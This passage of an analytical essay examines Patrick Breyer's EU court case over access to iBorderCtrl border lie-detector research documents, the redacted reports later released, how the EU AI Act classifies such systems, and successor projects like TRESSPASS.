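Breyer no longer disputed that the remaining documents were commercially sensitive. According to *Breyer Case*, the law firm De Bandt's summary of the 2023 judgment, he argued only that the public interest should have prevailed. The Court of Justice agreed that there can be a genuine public interest in documents about EU-funded research, but considered that interest too general to outweigh the commercial interests in a particular case.

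The Court of Justice did find two errors of law in the General Court's reasoning. One was to count access by EU institutions and member states as a way of meeting the public interest. They receive information for policy purposes and must keep it confidential, whereas Regulation 1049/2001 gives access to the public. An official's access to a report does not allow a journalist or a scientist to examine it.

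The General Court's other error concerned fundamental rights. It could not deny a public interest in the documents on the ground that the partners had a duty to respect those rights, because the duty did not guarantee that they had done so. People might need the documents to check whether the partners and the EU institutions had complied.

The appeal still failed because, in the Court of Justice's view, the General Court had added both arguments only for completeness. The General Court's decision could stand without them because it also rested on the findings that Breyer had relied on general considerations and that publishing the results would satisfy the public interest. ARTICLE 19, which had supported Breyer, objected that this postpones the debate until a technology is ready for deployment. The criticism is fair, because people need the information before the EU has spent all the money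 if they are to discuss whether it should fund a technology.

De Bandt sees the judgment as a first step towards recognising an overriding public interest in such cases. Although it did not get Breyer any more documents, it may well help the next applicant, because an authority can no longer answer concerns about fundamental rights just by pointing out that the rules protect those rights.

### Breyer's three principles

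On the day he lost the appeal, Breyer issued a press release titled *Breyer’s lawsuit forces EU to publish secret AI surveillance research*. The headline refers to what he won in 2021. He also claimed that the Court of Justice had set three principles for EU surveillance research, which ARTICLE 19 repeated almost word for word. These principles are easiest to check against the General Court's detailed rulings, which the appeal left in place.

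Breyer first claimed that REA may not withhold all information about a project as a trade secret, but "only" the tools and technologies developed in it. He is right that REA may not withhold everything, but wrong about "only", because the judges also let it withhold the strategy for approaching business partners, the division of work, the quality controls and the partners' recommendations on which existing products to use. He did not contest on appeal which documents were commercially sensitive, so the Court of Justice is also unlikely to have set a new limit on what REA may withhold as a trade secret.

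Breyer's next principle was that a project's results are not automatically trade secrets. This is correct, but it was hardly a victory for him. The General Court explained that only some results deserve protection (paragraphs 100 to 104) when it rejected his argument that the partners had no commercial interests worth protecting.

Breyer was also right that the public can get documents from a project that is still running. REA made its decision during the project, and the judges annulled part of it. But when they weighed the public interest, they counted the early stage of the research against him, which limits this right in practice.

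Breyer had been more careful when he announced his appeal. His *Breyer appeals court ruling on secretive EU AI „video lie detector“ research* accurately describes the 2021 judgment as opening up general discussion of reliability, ethics and legality, while keeping secret how these issues applied to iBorderCtrl itself. His first reaction, in December 2021, had been more optimistic. EU Reporter's *European Court of Justice* quotes his prediction that trade secrets would "no longer be a killer argument" against public access.

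### What REA released

On 7 September 2023, Breyer published the documents he had obtained. AlgorithmWatch counts about 45, most of them heavily redacted. In D 1.1, REA blacked out details on stigmatisation, profiling, automated decisions, measures against risks and "compliance with legal obligations". D 1.2 is almost entirely blacked out, including the sections on the ethical implications of false positives and on the system's cultural and religious implications. AlgorithmWatch calls it a textbook example of useless disclosure.

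Some of these redactions probably follow the 2021 judgment, which allowed REA to withhold the assessment of the project's own tools. Others look doubtful. For example, a section on how to define and classify false positives and false negatives "in the legal framework" sounds like the general discussion that REA was supposed to release, though this can't be confirmed without the text. The Court of Justice did not review REA's second round of redactions, because Breyer's appeal was about the public interest.

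In his press release, Patrick Breyer wrote that the released parts of the reports prove everyone involved knew that using the lie detector would be illegal and unethical. The developers had acknowledged the missing legal basis, which gives some support to his claim about legality. But the reports probably can't prove what everyone involved thought about the ethics, because most of the ethical assessment is blacked out.

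AlgorithmWatch later sent REA the same request word for word and obtained parts of seven more reports. Two of them, D 4.1 and D 4.2, describe the software platform. The other five, D 8.1, D 8.3, D 8.4, D 8.5 and D 8.7, are the reports that the General Court had let REA withhold completely. In D 8.4, only the general introduction to the section on monitoring ethical issues is readable.

In a passage of D 8.5 that REA left readable, the partners wrote that they were already advertising expanded services based on the project. They also pointed out that iBorderCtrl had many of the features planned for the Entry/Exit System, which records when non-EU visitors cross the border, and for ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation scheme. They called this a major asset for their plans to exploit the results. The passage reads like a sales pitch, and it's hard to see how a competitor could have used it to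 harm them. The information may have been more sensitive in 2019, but its later release at least casts doubt on the General Court's finding that everything in these reports was commercially sensitive.

The grant agreement bound the partners to confidentiality for the project's 36 months and another four years. That duty expired at the end of August 2023, a week before the Court of Justice ruled, so REA can no longer cite it as a reason for treating the reports as sensitive. REA can still keep the redactions if disclosure would still do harm, because the commercial interests exception comes from Regulation 1049/2001, which allows it to apply for up to 30 years, or longer if necessary. Anyone can make a new request, and REA would then have to examine whether its old refusals are still justified.

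## The EU AI Act and the projects that followed

While Breyer's case was in court, the EU wrote its first general law on artificial intelligence. The *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, bans a short list of uses and allows a longer list of high-risk uses under conditions. A lie detector like iBorderCtrl's would now be on the high-risk list. The Act would not forbid a border force from using it, but another law would have to permit its use.

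### How the Act classifies a border lie detector

Under the Act, an emotion recognition system is one that identifies or infers people's "emotions or intentions" from biometric data, such as images of their faces. This definition probably covers the Silent Talker module because lying involves an intention to mislead, although its developers could object that they measured micro-gestures and never claimed to read emotions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also gives the definition a broad scope. Under these guidelines, a system that counts someone's smiles performs emotion recognition only if it uses them to infer an emotion or intention. Neither these guidelines nor the Commission's accompanying *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) are binding, and only the Court of Justice can settle what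 the Act means.

The ban on emotion recognition, Article 5(1)(f), would not stop the border force from using a tool like iBorderCtrl. It covers only workplaces and educational institutions, has exceptions for medical and safety purposes, and mentions emotions but not intentions. Other bans could apply in unusual cases. The European Commission warns that a tool might count as illegal social scoring if it ranked migrants over time by their behaviour, including their online behaviour. A tool that predicted crimes from a traveller's gaze might also be illegal. iBorderCtrl's optional Twitter analysis brought it a little closer to social scoring, but a risk rating for one border crossing probably isn't a general score of someone's trustworthiness.

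Annex III, the Act's high-risk list, includes "polygraphs or similar tools" that authorities use in migration, asylum and border control. *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a page on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk site, gives an example that closely resembles the second round of lie detection in iBorderCtrl's original plan. While an officer questions a traveller, software analyses her answers and behaviour and gives the officer a "supplementary credibility indicator". Judging by the site's other examples, the Act would classify the parts of iBorderCtrl roughly as follows.

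| Part of iBorderCtrl | Likely treatment under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Avatar interview with lie detection | high-risk as a polygraph or similar tool, and probably as emotion recognition |
| Risk rating for each traveller | high-risk |
| Search for people hidden in vehicles | high-risk if it uses AI |
| Check that travel documents are genuine | not high-risk on its own |
| Traffic forecasts for managers | not high-risk |

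The lie detector would still be high-risk even if, as its developers usually argue, its score was one input among several and a guard made the decision. According to the European Commission, human involvement has no effect on whether a lie detector is high-risk, partly because guards may rely too much on its output. The Commission would also treat several modules as one system if their joint output influenced a decision about a person.

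### What the developers and the border force would have to do

The developers would have to train and test the system on sufficiently representative data and state its accuracy in the instructions, including its accuracy for particular groups of people where appropriate. But the Act requires only an "appropriate" level of accuracy and sets no minimum. A lie detector that is right 75 per cent of the time might pass if its developers documented the errors honestly, or an assessor might decide that it is too inaccurate for any decision about a traveller.

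Developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, but the European Commission expects an outside assessment if a border lie detector also counts as emotion recognition. For a system meant for immigration authorities, the Act assigns that assessment to the public supervisor, normally the data protection authority. Article 43 still lets developers assess their own systems if they fully apply the EU's harmonised technical standards, but most of those standards don't exist yet.

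The border force would have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before using the system, appoint trained people to oversee it and tell travellers that it was helping to make decisions about them. If guards turned a traveller away on the basis of its output, that traveller could ask them to explain its role in the decision. This partly addresses The Intercept's worry that rejected travellers would never find out.

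Article 50(3) separately requires that people be told when an emotion recognition system is analysing them. The European Commission (2026) explains in its final guidelines on transparency that this applies even if the analysis is done later from a recording, but that the notice need not give the reasons for the analysis. The duty does not apply to emotion recognition that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes. An ordinary entry check should fall outside this exception, though it may be hard to separate from crime detection where the same police force checks passports and looks for smugglers. The Commission's original proposal did not extend the exception to emotion recognition.

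High-risk systems also go into an EU database, most of which is public. Entries for border-control systems go into a secure section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. A journalist could not use the database to find out whether a country had bought a lie detector for its borders, and might have to request documents, as Breyer did.

Even a border force that met all these duties might still be breaking the law. Annex III covers border systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law", and the European Commission stresses that classifying a system as high-risk does not make it lawful. *EU finalises transparency rules for AI-generated content*, a note by the law firm Paul, Weiss, points out that giving notice of emotion recognition does not make it lawful either. Lawmakers added in Recital 60 of the Act that states must not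 use AI to get round their obligations to refugees. The Act therefore does not supply the legal basis that iBorderCtrl's developers admitted in 2018 was missing, and that the communication plan D 7.3 proposed to lobby for.

### Could a new iBorderCtrl avoid the Act as research?

The Act does not apply to AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research. iBorderCtrl would probably not have qualified for this exemption. In D 4.1, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, the partners wrote that they had developed each part "in a way that allows for quick real world deployment" once the EU funding ended. The Commission, however, told Reuters by email in 2021 that iBorderCtrl "was not expected to deliver ready-made technologies or products". Johansson had told Parliament in 2020 that any result would need careful assessment before use, including of whether it was acceptable to society.

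AlgorithmWatch slightly overstates the conflict when it calls the Commission's statement and D 4.1 fundamentally contradictory, because a funder may expect no finished product from a project even if its industrial partners hope to sell one. But the partners had reported their plans to REA, the Commission's own agency, in D 4.1. The Commission accurately called the project research but left out what the research was for. The omission mattered because the General Court also relied on iBorderCtrl being only research when it weighed the public interest in the documents.

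Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, even if the developers want to sell it. It would cover laboratory work like the suitcase experiments, but it excludes "testing in real world conditions", meaning temporary tests outside a laboratory or simulation. REA could have argued that its "controlled border management scenarios" were simulations. That argument would be much harder to make about the interview with The Intercept's reporter, who was crossing a real border.

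Article 60 requires any real-world test of a border lie detector to have a plan approved by the supervisor. The test can last six months and be extended once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time. Police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must not harm the participants and their data must be deleted. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the software's results about participants. The developers must report the outcome to the supervisor but do not have to publish it, so a project like iBorderCtrl could again end without the public learning how often the software was wrong.

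### Why lawmakers regulated lie detectors and did not ban them

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 classed polygraphs and the detection of emotional states at borders as high-risk. Parliament's negotiating position of 14 June 2023 went further and would have banned AI that infers emotions in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. But Parliament left polygraphs on the high-risk list, so the developers of a lie detector could have argued that their product inferred deception rather than emotion. According to European Sources Online, Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal on 9 December 2023 and formally adopted the Act the following spring. The deal kept the ban for workplaces and education but dropped it for law enforcement and border management.

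Opponents of border lie detectors used iBorderCtrl as an example throughout the negotiations on the Act. After the General Court's judgment in December 2021, Ella Jakubowska of EDRi argued that the Act would fail in its aims unless it ruled out practices like iBorderCtrl. When Patrick Breyer lost his appeal in September 2023, he said he was also fighting such technology in the negotiations. It is much harder to show that the project changed the text. The Act does not mention iBorderCtrl, and polygraphs were already on the high-risk list eight months before EDRi's statement. The row over the pilots in 2018 may have influenced the Commission, but there is no good evidence that it did.

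AlgorithmWatch suspects that lawmakers left borders out of the ban so that authorities could deploy systems like iBorderCtrl. This is possible, but D 4.1 shows only what the project's partners wanted, not why governments and Parliament agreed on the compromise.

Lawmakers' reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in schools can also support a ban at borders. They cited serious doubts about the science and the imbalance of power between the people who use such systems and those who have to submit to them. An asylum seeker is in a weaker position than most employees. The scientific doubts apply at borders too, and better documentation won't resolve them if the signal is too weak. The European Commission itself writes that emotion recognition has limited reliability and that people express emotions differently across cultures, which is a particular problem in a system for foreigners.

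Supporters of regulated use can reply that the Act's duties would force developers to measure a system's errors, including for different groups, before authorities used it on travellers. A broad ban might also block better methods, such as analysing what travellers say. And a poor lie detector does less harm if guards only use it to choose which bags to search. These are good arguments for research and for keeping the law open to revision, but weaker ones for letting authorities use today's face-based lie detectors. Lawmakers could ban those and lift the ban if independent tests showed that a system worked.

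In 2026 the EU extended its list of bans to AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine bans, and the one on emotion recognition still covers only workplaces and education.

### The rules in late 2026

The duties for high-risk systems in Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament and the Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards and the national bodies for assessing AI systems were late. They did this through the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments signed on 8 July. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, confirms the new date.

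The date for the transparency duties remained 2 August 2026. A border force that introduced a lie detector now would therefore have to tell travellers about the emotion recognition, but would not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements on accuracy, oversight and registration. Data protection law and fundamental rights would still apply. A system already in use before the new deadline could have even longer to comply. In May 2026, before the final amendments, datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gave 2 August 2030 as the latest date by which high-risk systems for public authorities must comply.

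The Commission's guidance on border lie detectors is also provisional. The Commission published a draft in May 2026 and intended to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act high-risk classification 2026*, a post by the compliance software company Secure Privacy.

As of late 2026, no EU border force is publicly known to be using or testing an AI lie detector. The Commission's examples of border guards using credibility indicators are hypothetical illustrations of the law. A secret trial is possible, and will remain hard to rule out after 2027 because the register for border systems is closed to the public.

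### What later projects took from iBorderCtrl

Several EU-funded border projects drew on iBorderCtrl, but not always on its lie detector. In the grant agreement for FLEXI-cross, which AlgorithmWatch obtained, the partners promised to use iBorderCtrl's "experience and knowledge", such as its ideas about mobility and its methods for reducing the time and cost of checking each traveller. They also wrote that they would consider the technologies iBorderCtrl had used. These could include the lie detector, but agreeing to consider it is far from planning to adopt it. Another project, METICOS, studied iBorderCtrl when designing its own system architecture.

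TRESSPASS, a project on risk-based border checks, came much closer to iBorderCtrl's controversial lie detector. Its partners wanted to build on the "results and concepts" that iBorderCtrl had tested at land borders. Their deliverable D6.4 describes MMCAT, a module they developed that analyses video of an interview for movements such as smiling, blinking, hand gestures and leaning. The partners hypothesised that the frequency or intensity of these movements could indicate "insincerity or nervousness" and so affect a traveller's risk level.

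AlgorithmWatch writes that the consortium behind iBorderCtrl also developed MMCAT, but the evidence it quotes is weaker. It is a statement that the TRESSPASS consortium "has been the Coordinator" of iBorderCtrl and two other projects. European Dynamics coordinated iBorderCtrl, so the statement probably means only that iBorderCtrl and TRESSPASS had members in common. It does not show that MMCAT contains any of Silent Talker's software.

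Silent Talker relies on combinations of micro-gestures, whereas the TRESSPASS partners started from visible behaviour that people already associate with nervousness. This brings MMCAT closer to the traditional signs of lying that psychologists have found unreliable. MMCAT would also be easier to classify legally, because software that infers nervousness from a traveller's face and posture is emotion recognition even on a narrow reading of the AI Act.
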